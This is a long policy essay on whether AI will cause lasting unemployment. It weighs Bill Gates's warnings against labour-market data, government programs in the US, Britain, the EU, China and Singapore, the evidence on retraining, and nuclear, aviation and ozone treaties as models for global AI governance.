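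Those numbers are small compared with the normal turnover of the American job market. The middle of McKinsey's range, 11 million people over nine years, is about 100,000 a month, while employers made 5.4 million hires in September 2026. But changing occupation is much harder than changing employer, and the comparison is reassuring only as long as employers keep hiring.

Dario Amodei made a far more drastic forecast in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. A year and a half later, unemployment is 4.0 percent. The forecast period runs until May 2030, though he has also begun to point out that when AI does 90 percent of a job, people can concentrate on the remaining 10 percent.

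Briggs found that automation eliminates few jobs when the economy is healthy and many more when growth slows. Routine jobs such as clerk, secretary and machine operator fell as a share of employment in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and the share did not recover. This supports Gates's view that jobs can disappear for good, but it does not show that the workers stayed unemployed, since total employment recovered after each of those recessions.

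### Why slow re-employment matters as much as layoffs

A simple formula shows how job losses turn into unemployment. Suppose that each month a share *s* of employed people lose their jobs and a share *f* of unemployed people find one. Unemployment settles at the level where the two flows are equal. If *u* is the unemployment rate, that means *s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*, which gives:

*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

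The inputs below are illustrative. The first row roughly resembles a healthy American economy.

| Lose their job each month (*s*) | Find a job each month (*f*) | Unemployment rate (*u*) | Average time out of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% | 30% | 4.8% | 3.3 months |
| 3% | 30% | 9.1% | 3.3 months |
| 1.5% | 15% | 9.1% | 6.7 months |
| 1.5% | 4.5% | 25% | 22 months |

Doubling the rate of job loss raises the unemployment rate as much as halving the rate of job finding. Unemployment could reach the 25 percent of 1933 without any rise in layoffs if the unemployed took nearly two years, on average, to find work. Fewer people would then lose their jobs each month than in the healthy economy, about 11 in every 1,000 members of the labor force instead of 14, because fewer would have jobs to lose. Low layoffs are therefore less reassuring when hiring is also low.

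Such a rise could be quick. If the job-finding rate suddenly dropped from 30 percent to 4.5 percent, unemployment would pass 15 percent within a year. Current figures show no sign of a fall near that size.

The same method can turn Goldman's estimate into unemployment rates. Suppose that 9 percent of workers in the healthy economy lose their jobs to AI, evenly over ten years and on top of the usual turnover. If they find new work as fast as everyone else, unemployment rises only from 4.8 percent to about 5.0 percent. If only 4.5 percent of them find work each month, it rises to about 6.3 percent. If the same losses all happen within two years, unemployment reaches about 5.9 percent by the end at the normal rate of finding work, and about 9.8 percent at the slower rate.

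So the same number of lost jobs could be barely noticeable or could double unemployment. Retraining and income support therefore matter even if forecasts are moderate, provided they get people back to work sooner or support them in the meantime. The calculation also misses some of the harm, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. That is how the American unemployment rate fell in November even though the number of jobs was falling.

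### Is this technology different?

Gates accepts that past breakthroughs created more jobs than they eliminated, but he told the Times, in an interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that the AI era is "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different". He has to show why, because two centuries of experience count against his claim.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics and governance, responded the day after Gates's essay appeared, in *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"* (Bryson, 2026). She pointed to work at the European Central Bank on whether generative AI is a break with the internet, or the internet with the telegraph, and wrote that there is no evidence so far that it is. She also objected that financial policy, not technology, caused the Great Depression.

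Bryson is right about the Depression, and her point weakens Gates's comparison with 1933. Unemployment reached 25 percent after banks failed and demand collapsed, so the figure does not show how a new technology would affect jobs. Her point does not refute Gates, though, because he uses the 1930s mainly as a contrast with job losses that a recovery would not reverse.

Her other argument leaves the question open, because evidence of a break would have to come from employment records, and the most capable agents have barely had time to affect those. But her argument does mean that Gates is relying on his judgment of what AI will be able to do, and people have wrongly predicted the end of work before.

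One reason for the historical pattern is that new technology creates new tasks, as AI has in Denmark. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who calls AI a "normal technology", says people are spending less time on the core task of their work and more on checking and supervising it. He expects AI to do for mental work what cranes did for physical work, where people still build the skyscrapers. Casey Mulligan, a former White House economist, built AI tools in two federal offices and said the tools helped increase demand for economists, according to EconoTimes.

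Falling prices can also save jobs, because customers buy more of whatever gets cheaper. If AI does 90 percent of the work in a product, sales must rise tenfold to keep employment steady. That is conceivable for software, because many small businesses would like programs they can't now afford, but not for tax returns, because people have no use for extra ones.

Even then, people who pay less for their tax returns can spend the savings on restaurant meals or a new kitchen, which creates work for cooks and kitchen fitters. Economies absorbed most of the workers replaced by earlier machines in this way, and this is the strongest reason to doubt Gates's forecast of lasting unemployment. His answer is that AI will take much of the new office work as well, and that robots will start doing construction and hospitality work by about 2030. His forecast therefore depends heavily on robots. If they come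 a decade late, there should still be plenty of physical work, though a dismissed accountant may not be trained for it or happy with the pay.

Slow adoption is another reason for doubt. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, lists eight reasons a manager might keep staff whom AI could replace, including having people to boss around, having someone to share the blame, and not wanting to feel like a bad guy. He also notes that the world economy grew by 2.9 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly less than the 3.2 percent of the 2010s, whereas a technological revolution should bring faster growth. Those figures end before the strongest agents arrived, but his point about managers is a good one.

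Gates would reply that a manager who keeps unnecessary staff will lose customers to a competitor who doesn't. That can take years in good times, because a profitable company can afford some waste. In a recession it no longer can, so managers who kept people on out of kindness or habit have to let them go all at once. If Goldman's account of past recessions applies to AI, slow adoption will postpone many of the job losses until the next downturn, when new jobs are hardest to find.

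## What governments have prepared for displaced workers

Joanna Bryson, the computer scientist who answered Gates's essay the next day, thinks he is wrong in his main complaint, that governments haven't started preparing. Bryson liked his call for new institutions, provided somebody pays for them, but wrote that most countries have already started, and that "pretending they haven't reduces the efficacy of that work". For example, a finance minister is less likely to expand an existing retraining scheme if someone as prominent as Gates has just said that none exist.

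Bryson named no countries, so her claim needs checking against actual programs. The wording Gates used, as Fortune (2026) quotes it, was "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era." Whether that is true depends on what counts as a plan. For displaced workers, a government with a plan should have at least these five things:

1. A forecast of who is likely to lose work and roughly when, which officials update as evidence comes in.
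2. A trigger, meaning a measured level of job loss at which help starts or grows without a new political decision.
3. An official or agency with the authority to act at that point.
4. Money set aside, or a law that releases it.
5. A way to reach people within weeks of their losing a job.

The trigger lets lawmakers prepare for job losses even though the forecast may prove wrong. They can pass a law now that releases money only if job losses reach a certain level.

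### The United States

The United States already helps people who lose their jobs for any reason. State unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's wages, usually for up to 26 weeks, and federal grants pay for some training. The Extended Benefits program, which Congress created in 1970, automatically lengthens payments when a state's unemployment is high. But the extension can start late and unevenly, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its economic policy framework, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of it. Molly Kinder, who studied clerical workers at the Brookings Institution, calls the American safety net for displaced workers threadbare, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*.

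The federal work specific to AI is mostly research. Under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Department of Labor promised an AI Workforce Hub to study how AI affects jobs, wages and skills. The department first planned to launch it in January 2026. In late April, an official said it would launch in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). By July, the US Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page listed 41 founding partners that had agreed to share data, including Amazon, OpenAI and Walmart, but it still described the hub's work in the future tense. The department also signed an agreement with the National Science Foundation in April to jointly research AI and the labor market.

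Good data would be valuable because the payroll records and household surveys disagree about young workers. But the hub will not pay or retrain anyone, and the US Department of Labor does not seem to expect the problem Gates describes. In its blog post *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce*, the department wrote that the greatest challenge would probably be the speed of change rather than job loss, a view that gives it little reason to prepare for mass unemployment.

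Some members of Congress are more worried. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, from the policy research group GovAI, counts six bills on AI and jobs that members introduced in the year to mid-March 2026. Most would improve data or pay for training, often through pilot projects, and the Economy of the Future Commission Act would set up a commission. GovAI doubts that pilots, grants and tax credits could grow quickly enough if AI's effects were faster or more severe than those of earlier technologies.

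Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced another of the six, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report the number of layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department every quarter. According to MeriTalk, they would also report jobs left unfilled because of AI, and any hiring and retraining that resulted from it. The unfilled jobs matter because the fall in young workers' employment has come from reduced hiring, which layoff counts don't include.

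The reports might not be very accurate, though. Companies may attribute layoffs to AI after a bad year because it sounds modern to investors, or blame the economy for layoffs caused by automation to avoid controversy. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Any of the six bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse. In December, Gates was still asking for federal money to track job losses.

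Private money has arrived sooner. In June, Associated Press' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) described the country as rushing into AI "without much of a plan" for job losses, two months before Gates used almost the same words. The article was about RAISE US, a new bipartisan group that is also behind some of the research on missing white-collar jobs. Fain's *No-Regrets Bets* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $500 million by August. Its co-chair Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, wants the country to prepare for a jobs shock as it would for a natural disaster. The comparison is a good one, because Gulf Coast states keep emergency supplies without knowing when the next hurricane will arrive. But a charity has no legal duty to help the unemployed, as states do to respond to hurricanes.

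### Britain

The British government has done more than the American one to put somebody in charge of preparing for displaced workers. In January 2026 it created an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor the labor market and advise ministers on when to introduce new policies, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *DSIT Announcement* (2026). The institute is a research charity that had campaigned for such a unit. The unit's advice is the closest thing here to a trigger for new policies.

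The unit had little evidence to base that advice on at first. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published the same day, said the available evidence "does not yet provide clear answers" to many of the most important policy questions. In June the government moved the unit into a new AI Economics Institute, chaired by the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson. The institute will use data from LinkedIn and more than 20 large companies to build scenarios of how AI could affect jobs and growth. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) says the institute is "not a policy-setting body".

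Authority therefore stays with ministers. In July the government gave the minister for AI a seat at Cabinet meetings and appointed a Minister for the Future of Work, according to IFOW's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026). The new prime minister also broke up the technology department that had created the unit. Britain now has named ministers for both AI and the future of work, which Gates does not find in Washington. But the staff who are supposed to warn them have had to adjust to a new institute and the loss of their old department within seven months.

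Much of the new help is training in how to use AI, which the UK government wants 10 million workers to have received by 2030. Only 21 percent of British workers feel confident using AI at work, according to research the government published in January. The training may help office workers keep their jobs, but it does much less for those who have already lost them and depend on the ordinary benefit system.

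### The European Union, China and Singapore

The European Union has a fund for displaced workers, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, but it has very little money. It was set up in 2006, and since 2021 it has covered jobs lost to automation as well as to trade. A government can apply when a company lays off about 200 people within a few months, and the money pays for training, advice and help with starting a business.

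In 2024 the EU cut the fund's yearly ceiling to €30 million in 2018 prices, or roughly €35 million today. If 10,000 people qualified in a year, it could spend about €3,500 on each. Much larger EU funds pay for training in general, and national governments pay unemployment benefits that are often more generous than American ones. A dismissed clerk in Denmark might therefore manage quite well without this fund, but mainly because of benefits and training that Denmark set up long before AI agents existed.

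China's government is spreading AI as fast as it can while it considers the effects on workers. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on using AI throughout the economy, in which it instructed officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation toward fields that create jobs. In January 2026 the labor ministry said it would prepare a policy on AI's effects on employment.

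Chinese labor arbitrators have made employers partly responsible for workers displaced by AI. In a case that Beijing's labor authorities publicized in December 2025, arbitrators found that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker simply because AI now did the job. A rule like this gives people time to move to other work within the company, but it protects only those who already have a contract, and it may make employers more cautious about hiring graduates.

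Singapore comes closest to having a plan. Its SkillsFuture program, which began in 2015, gives citizens credits to spend on approved courses, and in 2024 the government added S$4,000 for everyone aged 40 or over. Since 2025, people in that age group who take a long full-time course can get an allowance of up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years in total. This helps people who may be able to afford the course fee but not two years without pay. Another scheme pays up to S$6,000 over six months to job seekers who earned S$5,000 a month or less before losing their jobs.

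None of these schemes requires workers to show that AI caused their job loss. But Singapore is a rich city-state with one level of government and about six million people. It designed the schemes for a labor market in which most people who retrain can find a job. The table applies the five tests to each country or program.

| Program | Forecast | Trigger | Authority | Money | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
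| US unemployment insurance and training | None specific to AI | State unemployment, often late | States, under federal law | Payroll taxes and grants | Varies by state |
| US AI Workforce Hub | Research planned | None | None over benefits | None for workers | Not meant to reach them |
| Britain's institute and ministers | Scenarios in preparation | Expert advice | Ministers | AI training, ordinary benefits | Ordinary benefit system |
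| EU adjustment fund | None | About 200 layoffs | EU institutions, after a government applies | About €35 million a year | Slow, as each case needs approval |
| China's 2025 guidelines | Officials assess job risks | None | State Council and ministries | No dedicated fund | Case by case |
| Singapore's SkillsFuture and jobseeker aid | Regular studies of skills in demand | Losing a job or turning 40 | National government | Credits and monthly payments | Fast for those who qualify |

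### What the AI companies propose

The most detailed ideas about what should trigger aid to displaced workers have come from two of the companies whose products raise fears of job loss. In April 2026 OpenAI published proposals including a public wealth fund and a fast-response safety net, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Unemployment benefits would rise automatically once displacement passed a set level. OpenAI also suggested trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and the company offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them.

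Anthropic followed in June with a framework for the United States that has three levels, which depend mainly on the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes |
| --- | --- |
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants tied to employers, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have used theirs up, rules to slow displacement |
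| Above past peaks | Lasting income support, with new taxes and forms of redistribution still to be worked out |

Anthropic also wants a small government unit to track AI's spread through each sector and issue warnings. The payments at the second level would cover young people who have looked for a first job without success. This improves on ordinary unemployment insurance, which people who have never had a job usually can't claim.

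The main trigger is less well chosen. American unemployment has reached 10 percent only a few times since the Second World War, so by Gates's reasoning much of the damage would be done before the second level begins. The rate can also fall for bad reasons, as it did in November 2026 when people left the labor force. Anthropic recognizes this problem and wants governments to also watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labor force, but it does not say what levels should trigger a response.

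Gates does not want AI companies to lead, because of their commercial incentives, and Anthropic's framework illustrates how those incentives could cause problems. It includes a levy on AI use, measured by tokens, computing power or revenue, only at the third level, as one of several candidates that Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate". Gates would introduce such a tax while unemployment is still low. Anthropic may have good economic reasons for waiting, and it says it is willing to pay its fair share, but it would also save a lot of money if the tax came late or never. Bryson, who has no such financial interest, also dislikes Gates's version. She thinks robots can't be counted and would tax the people who make money from them.

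A company cannot pass a tax or run an unemployment office. Anthropic concedes that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to its rivals, so it asks for rules that apply to everyone. These proposals are useful drafts for a legislature, but dismissed workers cannot rely on them until one adopts them.

### Whether retraining works

Nearly every government that has acted has chosen training, and Gates's December letter asks for much more of it. The best evidence on how well training works comes from experiments that offered places to randomly chosen applicants and compared them with the rest. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff of Anthropic combined 56 such American studies in a review that Anthropic published. On average, an offer of training raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about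 $13,000. The government got back more than half of the cost through taxes and lower benefit payments, and the programs roughly broke even overall.

These results are respectable for an ordinary social program but small for an emergency. The midpoint of McKinsey's forecast is that 11 million people will change occupation by 2035. Offering them all places would cost about $143 billion and, at the average rate, put only 220,000 to 330,000 more people in work than would have found jobs anyway. The $500 million RAISE US has raised would pay for about 38,000 places.

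A few retraining programs do several times better than most. They work with employers in a growing industry, train people for specific jobs there and place them directly. Other organizations have often failed to copy them, and Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing retraining would probably fall short if AI displaced workers at scale. They recommend picking a leading program now, expanding it quickly for one group of workers and measuring the results. That would be a far better use of the next two years than waiting for a finished national scheme.

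Researchers disagree about whether retraining moves workers into jobs less exposed to automation. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, published by Google DeepMind in 2026, examines more than 23 million records from the main federal training program between 2017 and 2023. Participants rarely moved into less exposed work, and many went back to their old field. Their pay often rose, but that may be only because people tend to enter training after an unusually bad spell and would have recovered some of their earnings anyway.

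Karen Ni and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion. In a working paper described in Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025), they found that training benefited displaced workers even in occupations at risk of automation. Both findings can be right, because a bookkeeper who retrains and returns to bookkeeping at better pay has gained from the course but may need another one in three years.

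Training also makes sense only if people are out of work because they lack skills. In a paper that Fain summarizes, Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser who now advises RAISE US, distinguishes a lack of skills from three other possible problems: employers and applicants may fail to find each other, there may be too few entry-level jobs, or beginners may cost more than they produce. Gates mainly predicts a shortage of jobs, which training does not fix. Lipson thinks countries will not regret strengthening the links between education and work, whatever AI does. That is probably true, but better apprenticeships would not be enough if Gates is right.

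### Sixty years of trade adjustment

The United States has tried before to compensate people hurt by a change that benefited the country as a whole. President Kennedy wanted to lower tariffs, and Congress agreed in 1962 to help workers whose jobs went to imports. The program, Trade Adjustment Assistance, could pay up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, or longer for workers in training. The government had this plan before most of the damage happened, much as Gates recommends.

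The program then took seven years to help anyone. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recounts that workers had to prove that imports caused by trade agreements were the major reason they had lost their jobs, and that officials rejected all 26 applications over more than six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then applied stricter standards, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to under 15 percent over the next two years. Congress let the program lapse in 2022, and it now serves only workers approved earlier.

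Early evaluations were discouraging. Mathematica, a research firm, compared people who began receiving the aid in 1976 with others who had only unemployment insurance, and concluded that the services did little to reduce recipients' losses. Its best-known study, published in 2012, followed participants for four years. By then they had almost caught up with similar unemployed workers who had stayed out of the program, and were slightly ahead on some measures. But they had given up so much pay while training that they were still worse off overall. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, not counting any benefit from making freer trade politically possible.

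That figure may be unreliable for several reasons, some of which Mathematica acknowledged. Participants had looked for work during the Great Recession, four years may be too short to judge a long course, and people who join a program may differ from those who don't. The economist Benjamin Hyman addressed the last problem in 2018. Some Labor Department investigators approve many more petitions than their colleagues do, even within the same industry, so whether workers got help depended partly on who handled their case. Hyman could therefore treat the assignment of investigators almost like a lottery.

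Hyman used 20 years of census data and found that workers who retrained under the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although they gave up roughly $10,000 while training. The gains faded only in states where courses were short. Hyman calculated that the program was worth its cost to society, whereas Mathematica had concluded that it was not.

The different follow-up periods probably explain part of the disagreement, because in a four-year study, a worker who spends two years in a classroom has only two more to make up the lost pay. Hyman's method is also better at separating the program's effect from differences in who joins it. But it measures the effect on borderline cases, which a strict investigator would reject and a lenient one approve, so the result may not apply to everyone.

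Wage insurance, one part of the program, did well even over four years. It paid workers over 50 part of the difference, up to $10,000 in total, if they took a new job that paid less than their old one. Hyman and two colleagues compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percent more likely to be employed in the first two years and earned $18,000 more over four years, and the government got back more than it spent. Anthropic notes that trials in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Still, wage insurance would suit the 55-year-old construction worker in Gates's essay better than a long training course, if another job was available.

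The program's worst failure was that it reached so few people. By one estimate that Equitable Growth cites, as many as two million Americans lost jobs to Chinese imports in the early to mid-2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year and trained fewer than 50,000. Officials tried so hard to exclude people who had lost their jobs for other reasons that they also excluded many who qualified.

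A program for AI job losses would have more trouble with this rule. Imports appear in trade statistics, but nobody records when a team of six starts using an AI agent and doesn't replace the two people who leave. Equitable Growth therefore recommends better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for people in high-risk occupations, who would qualify automatically. President Nixon proposed something similar in 1973, replacing the trade program with more generous unemployment benefits for everyone.

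### Places that did not recover

Job losses in the towns hit hardest by Chinese imports leveled off around 2010, but almost a decade later a smaller share of adults there had jobs than in similar places that had faced less competition. Employment eventually grew again in many of these towns, but the new jobs were mostly in services and went largely to young people and newcomers rather than to former factory workers. So a region can recover even if the people who lost their jobs do not, and Gates fears much the same for the whole country.

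The U.S. government did very little for these places. In 1993 it set up a program of loans and grants for communities that lost jobs because of the North American Free Trade Agreement. The program took more than three years to start paying out, and its total budget was under $45 million. Job losses from AI may be spread more evenly, since most cities have accountants and call centers, and that would make the losses harder to notice than the closing of a steel mill.

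Failing to help displaced workers also had political consequences. In the 2004 election, voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, especially where officials had turned down many applications for aid. Counties with more approvals later gave Donald Trump slightly fewer votes. This research suggests that aid can reduce the kind of backlash Gates fears, provided workers receive it.

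### Building in a crisis

The US government had to improvise support for unemployed workers during the pandemic. In the spring of 2020, about six million Americans applied for unemployment benefits in a single week; the previous record was under 700,000. By the end of March, Congress had added $600 a week to everyone's benefits and extended them to freelancers, who normally get none.

The states then had to make the payments, often with decades-old computer systems. Congress had chosen a flat $600 partly because many states couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's former wage, so most recipients got more than they had earned at work. Many state systems couldn't handle the number of claims, and some people waited months for their first payment. Criminals exploited the rush to pay claims, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud had cost between $100 billion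 and $135 billion.

The pandemic spending, one of Gates's precedents for federal action, prevented much hardship. Congress could authorize it in a few weeks because unemployment insurance already existed, but could not have replaced the old computers that quickly, however much it spent. The episode supports Gates's argument for starting early better than it supports his confidence in the federal government.

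### How far the claim holds

Taken literally, "There is no plan" is unfair to Singapore and leaves out a good deal of work elsewhere. Bryson is right that many governments have started preparing. But the statement is close to true of the United States, where existing aid was not designed for AI and the newer work on AI consists of research, proposals and private donations. No large country seems to have all five parts of a plan, or to have tested its programs against job losses as large as Gates expects.

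The case for new institutions is weaker than the case for preparation because different countries lack different parts of a response. Britain has ministers in charge but no automatic trigger for aid, while the European fund has a trigger but almost no money. In the United States, the Labor Department and the states already have the authority to pay benefits and run courses. They most need a better trigger, modern computers and training that works for larger numbers of people. Congress could provide these without creating a new institution, as Etzioni would prefer. A coordinating body would be more useful for deciding when scattered signs of trouble add up to an emergency.

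In Marsano's summary, the step on jobs in Gates's December letter also sets no level of job loss that would trigger further help. Without one, Congress could have good figures on AI unemployment and still spend a year arguing over what to do about them.

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November, argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today. The argument is most convincing for routine repairs, such as replacing a state's unemployment computers or adopting a rule that automatically extends benefits on time, because these would help in the next ordinary recession even if AI had nothing to do with it.

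## Nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaties as models

Each country can repair its own unemployment system, but some of the dangers Gates describes cross borders. For those he wants a global AI organization that borrows from nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaties, which do different jobs. Nuclear inspectors check that governments are not turning reactor fuel into bombs, aviation officials write technical rules for an industry everyone wants to keep, and the ozone treaties got rid of a family of chemicals. Only the ozone treaties worked quickly, which makes them attractive to people who want fast action, but AI lacks some of the features that made them work.

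### Nuclear inspections

The first attempt to bring atomic energy under international control failed within a year. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control dangerous atomic activities, license all others and carry out inspections. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to *The Beginnings of the Cold War*, it would have stopped the Soviet nuclear program and left the United States with decisive superiority until the two sides had worked out the details. The Soviet government called for universal nuclear disarmament instead. It was also unwilling to give up its veto, according to the US Department of Energy, and it abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December. The United States had tested a bomb 17 days after Baruch spoke, which did not help its case. An AI agreement that required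 every country to stop development at its current level would invite the same objection from countries that were behind.

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency that would help countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The resulting International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates its official birth to 29 July 1957, when Eisenhower signed the American ratification of its statute. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* calls negotiating the agency in only four years an "incredible feat" for a world split between opposing blocs.

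At first the agency checked only some nuclear exports. Its main job came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, the five recognized nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and pursue disarmament.

The inspections resemble a bank audit, with uranium and plutonium in place of money:

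1. Each government reports how much nuclear material it has and where.
2. Inspectors visit, count and weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples. They leave seals and cameras behind.
3. If the figures don't match, the inspectors ask the government to explain and can request further access.
4. The IAEA reports serious suspected breaches to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what to do.

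Inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. They use a threshold called the "significant quantity". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the official definition, roughly the amount at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Critics think a bomb could need only half as much, or even an eighth.

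Inspectors cannot measure every container precisely, so they rely on random samples. Suppose material is missing from 100 of the 1,000 cans in a store. If inspectors measure *n* cans chosen at random, the chance that they miss the problem is about 0.9 to the power *n*. Measuring 22 cans gives them a slightly better than 90 percent chance of noticing, which is about the standard the IAEA sets itself for the most sensitive material. If material were missing from only eight cans, they would need to measure about 250 for the same chance. Inspectors therefore combine precise measurements of a few containers with quick checks of many.

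This method had a serious gap, because inspectors mainly checked what governments had declared. In the early 1990s the world learned that Iraq had come close to making nuclear weapons in secret facilities. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose standard text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must report more and let inspectors visit undeclared sites and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

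Each country decides for itself whether to accept the protocol, and 144 had it in force by June 2025, according to the IAEA. In 2024, 137 countries had both the protocol and a comprehensive inspection agreement, but the IAEA could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

The overall record is still good. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty. None acquired them as a member, and North Korea did so only after announcing its withdrawal. The system is also cheap. The IAEA's verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million, a small fraction of the cost of one large AI data center. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities, according to a speech its head gave to the United Nations (IAEA, 2025). The verification budget doesn't cover the national intelligence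 agencies whose tips lead inspectors to most suspected secret sites.

Inspectors also need governments to let them in. In November 2025, five months after military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the agency's head told its board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities but full inspections had not resumed (IAEA, 2025).

AI's closest equivalent to plutonium is the advanced chip, which is scarce, hard to make and countable. The comparison fails for finished models. An auditor can detect the removal of plutonium because less remains in the store, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so accounting would not reveal the copy.

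Alarming events did much to shape the nuclear system, as they did with the Department of Homeland Security. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led governments to negotiate seriously, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program led them to strengthen inspections.

### Aviation rules

Some people once wanted to take aviation out of governments' control too. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on books about technology and power, discusses Waqar Zaidi's history of these plans, which included an international air force to keep the peace. In the 1930s, The Economist considered the case for internationalizing aviation "overwhelming". Governments never agreed to this or to Baruch's nuclear authority, but they later accepted more modest oversight in both fields. This history is a reason to prefer a global AI organization that checks and coordinates over one that owns the technology.

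In December 1944, after five weeks of talks in Chicago, 52 countries signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation. It took effect in 1947 and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 members. ICAO sets standards in areas such as pilot licenses, runway markings and aircraft maintenance. A country that cannot follow a standard has to notify ICAO of the difference, so that others know what to expect. This flexibility makes it easy to join but allows many exceptions to the common standards.

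The convention gets its force from mutual recognition. Countries must accept each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licenses if the rules behind them meet the international minimum, and can refuse the aircraft if they don't. ICAO made safety audits compulsory only in 1999, 55 years after the Chicago conference. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that ICAO audits governments and leaves them to oversee the airlines. ICAO publishes the results of safety audits but shares those of security audits only with its members, in confidence.

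In 2015, after an ICAO audit found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of airlines, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. The United States lowered the country's safety rating, which kept Thai airlines from starting new services there until 2025. ICAO had no power to ground planes, but its audit gave countries with valuable airports the evidence they used to restrict access.

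A similar system could work for AI where a company needs access to a large market. The European Union can already restrict unsafe models' access to its market, and a shared audit would spare smaller countries from testing every model themselves. But an airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can inspect it, while a model can serve customers from a data center on another continent, and a downloaded model can run without further contact with its maker.

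Aviation also has a stronger shared interest in safety than AI does. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, insurers charge those airlines more, and aircraft makers lose orders, so nobody gains a lasting advantage from unsafe planes. People at risk from a virus engineered with AI may never have used the product, and a company or country that skips safety work may get ahead. Regulators also have years to examine a new airliner before it carries passengers, while AI companies release new models every few months.

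The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft. An AI agreement with the same limit would leave out the autonomous weapons that worry Gates, though that might make it easier to negotiate.

### The ozone treaties

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to research and cooperation but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported the severe thinning over Antarctica that became known as the ozone hole. In September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century.

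The Montreal Protocol's original limits would have done too little to protect the ozone layer. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in industrialized countries by 2000, and two years later they moved the date to 1996. Two-thirds of the members, including majorities of both richer and poorer countries, can speed up an existing timetable for all members without a new treaty. Panels of scientists and engineers regularly advise the members on what is necessary and possible.

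Three other rules brought nearly everyone in:

- **Trade.** Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, after a few years, sell to them. A country that stayed out risked losing its supply.
- **Time.** Poorer countries had until 2010 to stop using CFCs.
- **Money.** From 1991 a fund paid the extra costs those countries faced, such as converting a refrigerator factory.

Every UN member state has joined the ozone treaties. In 2022, a UN-backed scientific assessment projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

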